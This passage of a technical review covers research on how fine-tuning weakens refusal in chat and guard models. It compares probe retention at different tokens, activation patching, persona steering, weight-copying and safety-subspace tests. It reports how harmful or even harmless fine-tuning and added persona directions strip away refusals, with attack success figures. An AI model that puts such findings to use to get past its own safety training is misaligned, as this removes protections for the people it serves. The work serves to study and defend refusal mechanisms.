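The full study covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for every model on five datasets, three times each, and trained all the weights of two models on three of the datasets. They count refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that the model complies with rises by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 versions. Nearly all of these had been trained on general instructions. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusals,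 but the maths dataset GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B.

For each original model, the researchers fitted linear probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, at every layer and at both tokens. They applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions, using 288 new requests of each kind, and calculated

$$\text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

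If fine-tuning leaves the frozen probe's separation unchanged, retention is 1, and lower values mean that some separation was lost. The figures are medians over the deeper layers.

#### The request's last token

Retention here was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, and AUROC never fell below 0.9987. A version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests had a retention of 1.03. Retention was almost unrelated to the rise in compliance (Spearman correlation 0.16).

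In the versions with weakened refusal, a request's activation typically shifted by about half the distance between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, and in one version by 1.5 times that distance. But this shift barely affected the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the probe's direction.

#### The template's last token

At the template's last token, the versions with weakened refusal had a median retention of 0.38, compared with 0.87 for the others. The original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the first group but never flagged a harmless one. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were.

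Separation fell because the gap between the mean scores shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Together, these changes would reduce separation to about 0.41 (0.53/1.30) of its original value. The probe still ranked the requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

The bank robbery request can be scored on a scale where 0 is the original model's mean for harmless requests and 1 is its mean for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the request scored 1.02 in the original model, 1.01 after fine-tuning on GSM8K and 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. At the request's last token, the probe classified it as harmful in all three models.

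Compliance rose more in versions with lower retention. The correlation was −0.87 across all 138 versions and ranged from −0.93 to −0.69 within single models. Individual requests showed the same pattern. In the versions with weakened refusal, the median score at the template's last token was 0.39 for requests the model complied with and 0.62 for those it still refused. At the request's last token, the requests it complied with still scored 0.95.

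But the score does not determine whether the model complies. After the same Alpaca training, the score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, a larger drop than for the bank robbery request, yet the model advised against it. The score for a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. Retention isn't comparable between models either. Qwen3-32B retained 0.57 to 0.76 after fine-tuning that raised compliance by 11 to 20 points, while five Gemma versions retained 0.42 to 0.50 although compliance rose by at most 8 points.

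The signal also changes before most of the behaviour does. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45. Compliance had risen by 9 points by then, compared with 22 at the end. This would fit a model that refuses until the signal drops below some cut-off, since an early fall would bring many requests close to the cut-off without yet changing the answer. It would also fit a model whose activations change quickly but which needs more training to write a compliant answer.

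### How much of this is about harmfulness?

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways. The table gives median retention for versions with weakened refusal and for versions that kept their refusal behaviour.

| Probe or prompts | Request's last token: weakened / kept | Template's last token: weakened / kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
| Refit linear probe | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
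| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
| Frozen probe on XSTest | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
| Frozen probe on unseen sources | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| Control: length of the request | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.72 |

Refitting the linear probe recovers only about half of the separation lost at the template's last token, so about half of the loss was due to drift.

The control probe tests whether a request is longer than usual for its class, which is unrelated to harm. It also lost separation at the template's last token, even in the versions that kept refusing. Fine-tuning evidently disturbs this token in general, so a loss there isn't a sign of damage to safety in particular. But harmfulness separation followed refusal more closely than length separation did. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less harmfulness separation than every version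 that kept refusing, though in OLMo-2-13B the difference was only 0.45 versus 0.46. The same was true of length separation in only two models.

The near-perfect results at the request's last token are less impressive than they look, because the probes may be detecting wording here too. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca and a similar dataset, Dolly. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier that only counts words can separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992.

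On XSTest, where alarming words don't reveal whether a request is harmful, retention at the request's last token was still 0.96, though only 0.80 in Ministral-8B. This is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning preserves more than sensitivity to alarming words.

Results on XSTest also weaken the other half of the finding, the link between refusal and the signal at the template's last token. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, that signal hardly fell on XSTest prompts, and versions with weakened refusal retained slightly more of it (0.94 and 1.01) than versions that kept refusing (0.91 and 0.96). At least in those models, this link depends on the choice of prompts.

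On requests from datasets that Cao and colleagues had not used to fit the probes, retention at the request's last token fell to 0.84. The AUROC dropped by at most 0.07, but it had started at only 0.83 to 0.96. Even before any fine-tuning, the original threshold caught only 27–51% of the harmful requests in these datasets. Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor at the request's last token keeps working after harmless fine-tuning. That is true for requests like the ones used to set it up, but the monitor did not work well on other requests before fine-tuning either.

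The probe at the template's last token has the opposite fault. It caught 97–99% of the unseen harmful requests but also flagged 47–83% of a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, whereas the probe at the request's last token flagged only 1–6% of them. This supports Zhao and colleagues' view that the template's last token mostly reflects the model's inclination to refuse.

Cao and colleagues ran no causal test at either token. Their results show that harmfulness is still readable in models that comply, but not that the models use this information or that the change at the template's last token causes them to comply. One useful experiment would be to restore the original score at that token and check whether refusals return. An easier one would be to ask the fine-tuned Llama Zhao and colleagues' question and check whether it answers "Certainly" about the bank robbery.

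### Fine-tuning on harmful data

To study deliberate attacks, Lee and colleagues used LoRA to train six chat models on up to 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. With 100 examples, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from at least 91% to at most 6%.

Frozen probes, applied at the last token of the prompt and at four depths in each model, had AUROCs from 0.750 to 0.995 over 72 combinations of model, depth and training run. In 67 of these, the probe had a higher AUROC than a word-counting classifier, which scored 0.834 to 0.846. At the original threshold, however, accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of the 72, where guessing would give 50%. So at this token, an attack with harmful data has a similar effect to harmless fine-tuning. The probes still mostly rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the original threshold is badly misplaced.

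The researchers fitted and tested these probes on the same prompts, which could inflate the AUROC. When they used separate prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.824, hardly better than the 0.813 for word counts, to 0.942.

#### Base models pass the same test

Lee and colleagues also fitted new probes on the base versions of three of their models. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat versions. Pretraining alone therefore accounts for most of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

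If an attacked model still separates harmful from harmless requests, that doesn't mean any of its safety training has survived, because a model without safety training separates them nearly as well. Models learn to recognise harm in this sense mostly during pretraining, and there is little reason to expect a short fine-tuning run to remove that ability.

#### Replacing the activations

Lee and colleagues ran a causal test. They fed the same tokens to the original model and the attacked model. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's whole activation with the original's for every token of the prompt and the answer.

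In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations at layer 12 resulted in a refusal rate of at most 5%, while replacing them at layer 15 restored it to 77–91%, close to the original 92–96%. Activations taken from the original model on a harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the procedure doesn't simply make the model refuse everything.

The attacked model's later layers can therefore still turn the right activations into a refusal, even though the attack changed their weights too, but they no longer receive a suitable input. Restoring only the original value along the refusal direction recovered little in Llama, so the missing input seems to involve more than one direction. This is a reason to doubt that restoring the probe's score would be enough to repair the models in the study by Cao and colleagues, although harmful and harmless training data may affect models differently.

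A developer may not be able to protect refusal at the layer where it returns. When Lee and colleagues froze the weights of layers 0 to 17 in Llama and repeated the attack with 100 examples, refusals still disappeared.

#### A broken route from harm to refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning leaves a model's information about harm in place but breaks the connection between that information and refusal. They trained all the weights of several models on only 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3's instruct version rose to 75.4%. For two other aligned versions, it rose from zero to 85.7% and 59.6%. The models' recently acquired skills, such as answering science questions, declined much less.

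Guo and colleagues infer from this contrast that the route to refusal is especially fragile. The contrast fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. A model either refuses a request or complies, so a modest change in its activations can switch its response to many requests at once. Accuracy on science questions may not change so abruptly. A model that had partly lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests could also show the same contrast, so behaviour alone can't show whether fine-tuning damaged that distinction or the route to refusal. The evidence from the request's last token supports their account better than the behavioural comparison does.

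If fine-tuning weakens refusals by breaking the link between recognising harm and refusing, developers could try to strengthen that link. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, intended to make models harder to jailbreak. This would help preserve refusals only if the coupling survived later fine-tuning.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports that models trained against a frozen probe shifted their activations across the probe's decision boundary but still wrote mostly harmful text. The paper also reports that harmfulness remained linearly encoded in these models.

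### Studies that found damage

Two studies from May 2026 reached a more pessimistic conclusion, namely that fine-tuning damages the geometry itself.

#### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, usually to protect another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and compared final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt. The "Fisher score" in the table is the distance between the harmful and harmless means divided by the sum of the two classes' spreads, so it is similar to $d'$.

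| Guard model | Refusals | CKA with original | Fisher score | Distance between means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% → 0% | 0.00 | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 5% → 15% | 0.83 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% → 5% | 0.83 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 |

Granite Guardian appears to have completely lost the distinction between harmful and harmless content. Hossain and colleagues think this is because guard models are specialised and concentrate safety information in a few directions, which makes the information efficient to use but easy to destroy.

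The zeros in the table suggest another explanation, that the fine-tuned model's final activations were zero for every prompt, either because the model had broken down or because of a numerical error. This would also explain why the average cosine between the old and new activations was 0.00. A model in that state would have lost every distinction, not just the one between harmful and harmless prompts. Hossain and colleagues describe its answers as incoherent and off-topic, which fits this explanation. The training was also mild, with about as many steps as the LoRA runs of Cao and colleagues and a tenth of the learning rate. A probe for an unrelated property, such as prompt length, would show whether the damage was specific to safety.

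The other two models look much less like a collapse. In WildGuard, the distance between the class means fell by 28%, but the spread fell by about as much, so the classes were as separable as before. Yet its refusal rate dropped from 35% to 5%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupted how WildGuard uses the signal, which agrees with the results for chat models. In LlamaGuard-3, separation fell while refusals rose.

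The behavioural figures are weak evidence. They come from a keyword search of answers to 20 harmful prompts, so WildGuard's fall is a change from seven refusals to one. Keyword searches also suit chat models better than models that output classifications. Before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard-3's answers counted as neither refusal nor compliance.

Hossain and colleagues argue that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety behaviour better than measures of how far activations have moved. Their table supports this only for Granite Guardian. LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard have the same CKA, but their refusal rates changed in opposite directions.

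#### A shrinking refusal signal

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured how strongly harmful prompts activate a small set of refusal directions from the original model. If $B$ is a matrix whose columns are these directions, at right angles to one another and of unit length, their measure of alignment for an activation $h$ simplifies to

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\lVert B^\top h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

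This is the share of the activation's length that lies within the refusal directions. They also measured the length $\lVert B^\top h \rVert$ itself, relative to the original model, and recomputed the refusal directions at each checkpoint to see how far they had drifted.

During fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and relative length fell from 1.00 to 0.68. Drift rose from 0 to 0.31, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 7% to 41%. Alignment and relative length fell by nearly the same proportion, so the activations kept about the same overall length, but less of it lay along the refusal directions.

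These measurements concern refusal, so they don't conflict with the finding that harmfulness is still represented at the request's last token. They resemble the fall that Cao and colleagues found at the template's last token. They also cover only harmful prompts, so the two classes could be as far apart as before if harmless prompts moved in the same way.

The initial alignment of 0.91 is surprisingly high, because it means that the refusal directions, of which there seem to be four, accounted for about 83% of the activation's squared length in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Directions that account for so much of the activation probably include something common to all prompts, perhaps a few of the outlier coordinates that dominate raw cosine similarities. Some of the fall in alignment could therefore have little to do with refusal.

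The training method also matters. The final figures match those Asif and Amiri give elsewhere for ReFT, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains small edits to the activations. Because ReFT edits activations directly, it may well move them more than ordinary weight training does.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing causation. They penalised edits along the refusal directions, and as they strengthened the penalty, the share of successful attacks fell from 41% to 7%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.749. This suggests that keeping the refusal directions intact helps to preserve refusals. But a training penalty can also protect refusals by making the model learn less from the harmful examples. Penalising random directions of similar importance would help to separate the two explanations.

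In the main experiment, ten harmful examples were enough to make Llama comply with about 70% of AdvBench requests after LoRA training. Its answers still scored 0.89 on a measure of awareness that the request was harmful. This is behavioural evidence, obtained without a probe, that a model can comply with a request while still representing its harm.

### Model type, token position or measure?

Whether a model is a guard model or a chat model explains little of the disagreement, because the three guard models differ from one another as much as they differ from chat models. The one clear collapse, in Granite Guardian, may be a general breakdown. Granite Guardian is also the smallest of the three, so its size, and not only its specialisation, could explain why it differs.

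Token position explains more of the disagreement between the studies. The evidence that the representation of harmfulness survives almost intact comes from the request's last token, and neither of the studies that found damage reports a result there. Hossain and colleagues read the last token of the whole prompt, and Asif and Amiri measured refusal directions. Cao and colleagues also found a substantial loss at the template's last token. So, apart from the Granite Guardian case, the studies mostly use different names for the same kind of change.

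The choice of measure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, as given earlier, so it hardly changes as long as the separation $d'$ stays large. The table compares two probes that start with separations of 8 and 2.

| Share of separation retained | AUROC, starting from $d' = 8$ | AUROC, starting from $d' = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
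| 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

A probe can therefore have a nearly perfect AUROC at a retention of 0.38 if the prompts were very easy to separate at the start, as those of Cao and colleagues were. On harder prompts, the same proportional loss would make the probe almost useless. Researchers using different prompts could therefore disagree about whether the signal survived the same change to the model.

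Some of the conflict is about behaviour rather than probes. Asif and Amiri found that 34–39% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded after LoRA training on GSM8K. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, also with LoRA, it complied with 0.3% of harmful requests in each of three runs. The prompts and scoring differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Details of the training must matter as well, and neither study's results should be generalised to all fine-tuning.

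#### Could token position explain Duan's losses?

Duan's probes used the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, the token that Cao and colleagues found to be unstable. This choice may have caused much of the AUROC loss that Duan found after light fine-tuning, but Duan did not test this.

The main reason to think so is the length control, a probe for a property unrelated to harm, which kept only 0.58 to 0.72 of its separation at the template's last token. Duan's most fragile probe, for personal information, started with an AUROC of 0.855 and lost 0.13 to 0.15. By the formula above, it kept about 0.51 to 0.57 of its separation, only slightly less than the length probe in models with weakened refusal. Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, and XSTest prompts also held up relatively well at this token in the study by Cao and colleagues.

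The results of refitting count against the inference. New probes recovered nearly all of the AUROC that Duan's probes had lost, but only about half of the lost separation for harmfulness at the template's last token. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but drift may account for a larger share of Duan's losses. Training on personal information could also have damaged the personal-information probe regardless of which token it used.

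## What does safety training change, and can the change be located in the weights?

If developers knew which weights make a chat model refuse, they could protect those weights during later fine-tuning, or at least check whether an update had damaged them. They can't identify these weights by comparing activations, because a small change to the weights can connect an old representation to a new output without changing the representation.

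### A toy model with two layers

Suppose a model's first layer turns each request into two numbers: $t$, which represents the topic, and $h$, which is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for all others. The second layer computes a refusal score

$$s = c_t\,t + c_h\,h$$

and the model refuses when $s$ is above 1. In the base model, $c_t$ and $c_h$ are both 0, so it never refuses. Safety training raises $c_h$ to 1. Harmful requests now score 2, and the model refuses them all.

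The first layer's activations are exactly the same in both models. CKA is 1, and a frozen probe detects harm perfectly in each. Someone who asks where safety is in this model could mean three things:

- **Decodable:** a classifier can read harm from the first layer's output, in both models.
- **Causal:** changing $h$ changes the answer in the chat model, but not in the base model.
- **Stored:** copying $c_h$ from the chat model into the base model is enough to make it refuse, so the difference between the models is in the second layer's weights.

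Storage is the hardest of these to determine. Deleting the first-layer weights that compute $h$ would also stop the refusals, although safety training did not change those weights. An experimenter could therefore locate safety in the first layer by deleting weights, but in the second by copying them.

Training could also have produced the same behaviour by a different change. Suppose $c_h$ had started at 0.1, so that harmful requests scored 0.2. Training could then have raised the score to 2 either by raising $c_h$ to 1 or by multiplying $h$ by ten in the first layer. Knowing how the finished model refuses therefore isn't enough to tell which weights training changed.

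### Early evidence of small changes

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something like this in GPT-2 medium, a small base model. (They are a different team from the one that replaced activations in attacked chat models.) They studied toxic language rather than refusal, and concentrated on the MLPs, the small networks in each layer that work on one token's vector at a time. An MLP's output is a sum over its units,

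$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $g$ is a fixed function that is close to zero unless $x$ points towards $k_i$. Each unit waits for its own pattern $k_i$ and then adds its own vector $v_i$ to the residual stream.

Some of these vectors $v_i$ made insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations reduced the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305. Preference training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations reduced it to 0.208.

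The training barely changed the weights, and every set of weights, including the toxic $v_i$, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic units fired less often because the residual stream had shifted away from their $k_i$. This shift came from tiny changes to many units in earlier layers. Preference training had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, since toxicity went back up to 0.458 when the researchers made a few of the toxic units easier to trigger.

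Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small and spread out because preference training penalises the model for departing from its original predictions. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the pattern may not hold there.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied a behavior closer to refusal. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object. The combination determines whether an input is unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". They then used safety fine-tuning to teach the models to answer unsafe inputs with a special "null" token.

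To see what the training had done, they subtracted an MLP's old weights from its new ones:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

For an activation $a$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W a$. This change was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed in directions that the old weights hardly used, so unsafe inputs formed a separate cluster. Successful jailbreaks had activations similar to those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them and the model answered.

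This makes safety training look like a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model. But the artificial task favours that result, since one fixed response is correct for every unsafe input. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared pretrained models with chat models, so the differences also include what the chat models learned about following instructions.

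### Which parts of the model write the refusal?

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. They investigated separately which parts of the network make harm decodable and which push the model towards refusing.

To measure the push, they treated each intermediate activation $x$ as if it were the model's last, and computed the score $z(x)$ that it would give every possible next token. With $R$ a set of words typical of refusals and $C$ a set typical of compliance, the refusal evidence in $x$ is

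$$E(x) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(x)}$$

An attention module or MLP "writes" refusal if adding its output raises $E$. Subtracting the average change in $E$ for harmless prompts from the average change for harmful ones leaves the part that responds to harm.

Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and chat training did not systematically improve detection. Jain and colleagues found that safety training pushes the representations of safe and unsafe inputs further apart. But they averaged over tokens from the end of the input into the answer, so some of that separation may reflect differences between the responses.

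Refusal writing by MLPs increased in all 18 pairs, and refusal writing by attention increased in 12. The MLPs' writing also became more specific to refusal, as their refusal writing rose from 1.10 to 4.20 times their effect on control sets of words. The share of MLP refusal writing in the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

These figures show where a computation happens, which may not be where the weights changed. An MLP's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so an MLP with unchanged weights can contribute more to refusal if earlier layers change its input. In GPT-2, changed inputs reduced the output of the toxic units, whose weights had barely moved. The measure also favours late layers, because they turn the model's internal state into particular words.

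#### Swapping the modules' outputs

Weng and colleagues also ran causal tests in chat models. They replaced some attention outputs from harmless prompts, just before the answer, with those from matching harmful prompts. Then they repeated this while resetting the MLP outputs in selected later layers to their original values.

| Model | Normal | Attention outputs replaced | Replaced, with later MLPs reset |
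|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

The table gives refusals per 100 harmless prompts, with the models' reasoning switched off. In the first three models, the attention outputs evidently contain something that leads to refusal, and most of its effect passes through later MLPs. In Qwen3.5-9B, replacing the attention outputs did not change the number of refusals.

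In a separate test on new prompts, later MLPs contributed more to the shift in refusal evidence than attention at the same layers did. Resetting the MLPs removed 27–83% of the shift. Resetting attention removed at most 19%, and in two of the three models it made the shift larger.

The choice of layers matters less. Resetting a random set of later MLPs removed 30–84% of the shift, compared with 64–87% for the selected set. In Gemma, resetting either set was almost equally effective. Refusal seems to build up over many MLPs, and there may be no single layer that a developer could protect.

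#### The start of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If something gets the model past those tokens, such as a compliant-sounding opening, the rest of the answer may well be harmful. The opening words of an answer could also steer Olmo-3's base model towards refusal or compliance, so the dependence on the opening probably predates safety training.

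Weng and colleagues found a similar concentration in six models that reason before they answer. Probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but refusal writing stayed weak until the answer began, when it jumped. However, the measure counts words that typically open a refusal or a compliant answer. A word like "Sorry" is unlikely in the middle of the reasoning even if the model is already set to refuse, so a low score there doesn't show that refusal is determined late.

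### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Nguyen and colleagues found that three training methods gave three different refusal directions, and that the components important for refusal differed as well. They swapped the activations of individual attention heads and MLPs between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much each swap affected refusal. Researchers who locate the refusal mechanism in one model therefore may not know where to look in a model trained differently.

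In Llama-3.1-8B, after training on example answers, a single attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect on refusal, and it worked against refusal. After training on examples with reasoning about safety, the MLP in layer 31 dominated and strongly promoted refusal. Preference training spread the effect over many MLPs. In Gemma-2-9B, example answers and preference training both spread the effect fairly evenly over heads and MLPs, while the reasoning examples produced a few dominant MLPs. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training.

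The base model therefore doesn't fully determine where refusal ends up. The exact rankings of components are less certain than this conclusion. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the rankings in two of the Gemma models changed considerably (rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.45). They also trained with a single random seed, so another run of the same method might give different results.

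#### Several directions, one effect

A single model can have different directions for different kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt that a model might decline. Some prompts were harmful, while others were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly orthogonal.

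Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because the different kinds of refusal share a core of common features, while each also has some features of its own.

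Removing the directions revealed differences between them that were not apparent when they were added. With the safety direction projected out, the models refused few harmful prompts but still declined about 30–50% of the incomplete, unsupported or personal ones. Several directions seem able to trigger the same refusal response when added strongly enough. A developer who checks only the safety direction after an update could miss damage to the others.

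#### Refusal also depends on persona

A model can have an intact refusal direction and still not refuse. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, added a direction for a compliant character to the activations of two chat models. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although over half of the answers were incoherent or otherwise unusable. The added direction was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction (cosine −0.18), so it didn't simply cancel the refusal direction.

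Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts as a gate in the late layers, after the model has computed whether to refuse. Their main evidence is that projecting out the persona direction at one late layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, while projecting out a random direction did nothing. But they had added the persona direction at that same layer, so the projection removed it before it could affect anything. Projecting it out at an earlier layer had to fail because it had not yet been added.

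Projecting the direction out two layers later is more informative. It restored refusals to 85.9%, so most of the direction's effect had not yet spread into other directions. This supports the claim that a persona can override refusal late in the network, at least when an experimenter adds it there. It doesn't show that a persona normally acts at those layers, or that fine-tuning weakens refusals in this way.

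### Is safety in a small part of the weights?

All of these experiments change activations. Other researchers work on the weights directly, and several have concluded that a small part of the model is responsible for safety. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports that Wei and colleagues (2024) found safety-critical regions that make up about 3% of a model's parameters. Pruning those weights makes safety collapse. Li and colleagues (2025) identified a set of "safety layers" in aligned models. Other studies cited by Nguyen and colleagues trace safety to about 50 attention heads, 5% of neurons or a single neuron.

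These claims could all be true of parts that are necessary for safety, but they can't all describe the one place where it is stored. Removing a necessary part can disable safety behavior even if that behavior also depends on other parts. A small percentage of the weights can also be a large number, since 3% of a model with 7 billion parameters is 210 million weights.

#### Copying weights into a less safe model

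A better way to test where the change is stored is to copy weights from a safer model into a less safe one, as in the toy model. Zong and colleagues did this with RealSafe-R1-7B and the model it was trained from, a reasoning model DeepSeek had distilled. The safety training used about 15,000 examples. Since the starting model could already reason and follow instructions, the difference between the two comes mostly from safety training.

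The researchers selected 100 harmful prompts that the safer model refused and the original answered. They selected 100 harmless prompts in the same way to study mistaken refusals.

| Weights copied from the safer model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| Everything in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
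| Everything in the second half | 44 | 7 |
| Everything in the middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Best single block of four MLPs (layers 8–11) | 13 | 1 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that MLPs matter much more than attention for refusal, and that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network. The MLP result is strong and agrees with the activation experiments. But the MLPs in this model have about seven times as many weights as the attention modules, so copying them transfers far more of the changes made by training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an average MLP weight matters more for refusal than an average attention weight.

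The evidence for the middle layers is weaker. Copying layers 8–11 produced the most refusals, but the next best block, layers 20–23, produced nearly as many, with 11. In a pair of Llama models tested with 30 prompts per dataset, copying layers 8–11 produced at most two refusals, and on one dataset no single block produced any.

The table is better evidence that the change is spread out. The tests that copied only the attention weights or only the MLP weights account for at most 69 of the 100 refusals in total, even if no prompt is counted twice. At least 31 refusals therefore depend on both kinds of weights, or on some of the few weights that neither test copied. By the same arithmetic, at least 32 depend on weights from both halves of the network.

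The blocks also interact. When Zong and colleagues added MLP blocks one at a time, choosing the most useful remaining block at each step, refusals rose to 64 with six of the seven blocks and then fell to 61 with all seven. The drop is small, but smaller tests showed similar drops in both model pairs. An MLP from the safer model was trained on input from that model's other layers, so it may help little, or even do harm, when its input comes from different layers.

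This could also explain why activation experiments point to late MLPs while the best block to copy is in the middle. The changed weights in the middle of the network may alter the input to the late MLPs, which then produce the refusal.

#### No subspace for safety alone

Even if safety is spread over many weights, it could occupy a few directions in the space of possible weight changes. If so, a developer could remove those directions from any later update and keep the rest of the update. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five Llama and Qwen models.

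They first subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version. A singular value decomposition splits such a difference into directions, ordered by how much of the change they account for, and the top $k$ directions form a candidate "safety subspace". With $P_k$ the projection onto that subspace, they divided later fine-tuning updates $\Delta$ into two parts:

$$\Delta = P_k \Delta + (I - P_k)\Delta$$

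For updates from both maths problems and harmful examples, the share within the subspace was about what its size alone would predict. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update. Keeping only the part within the subspace made the maths update more useful and the harmful update more harmful than keeping a random part of the same size. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the subspace's directions strongly affect behaviour, whatever the training teaches.

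The top directions can have very little advantage over random ones when the measure is harm. With 75% of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 on a five-point harmfulness scale with the top directions and 3.55 with random ones. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.90 with the top directions and 1.92 with random ones. But any two selections of 75% of the directions overlap heavily, so this comparison is unlikely to show much difference.

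The more practical test used training data of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. Removing the top directions from the resulting update lowered harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, but damaged maths ability more. A defence based on this subspace would therefore be worse than deleting part of the update at random. Directions from a model trained only on safe answers were no more specific to safety than those from general alignment training.

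These experiments rule out a safety subspace made of the directions in which alignment training changed the weights most. Safety could still depend on smaller changes, just as harm can account for very little of the variance in activations. The small sets of weights that Wei and colleagues found also needn't line up with any of these directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping subspaces. This is compatible with the success of linear probes, because two groups of points can spread over the same plane and still lie on opposite sides of a line.

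### Why harmless training might reach safety weights

Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals. This is surprising if safety depends on only a few directions, because a harmless update should mostly miss them. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random update has almost no component in any small subspace. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on curvature, which is how the slope of the training loss changes as the weights change.

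The argument depends on three conditions. Safety must be very sensitive to weight changes along a few directions. Training on the new task must at first move the weights at right angles to those directions. The new task's loss must also be curved so that movement in other directions gradually creates a slope along the sensitive ones.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let $x$ be a weight that matters for the new task and $y$ one that matters for safety, both starting at 0, and let the new task's loss be

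$$L = -x - \gamma x y$$

Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, so over training time $\tau$

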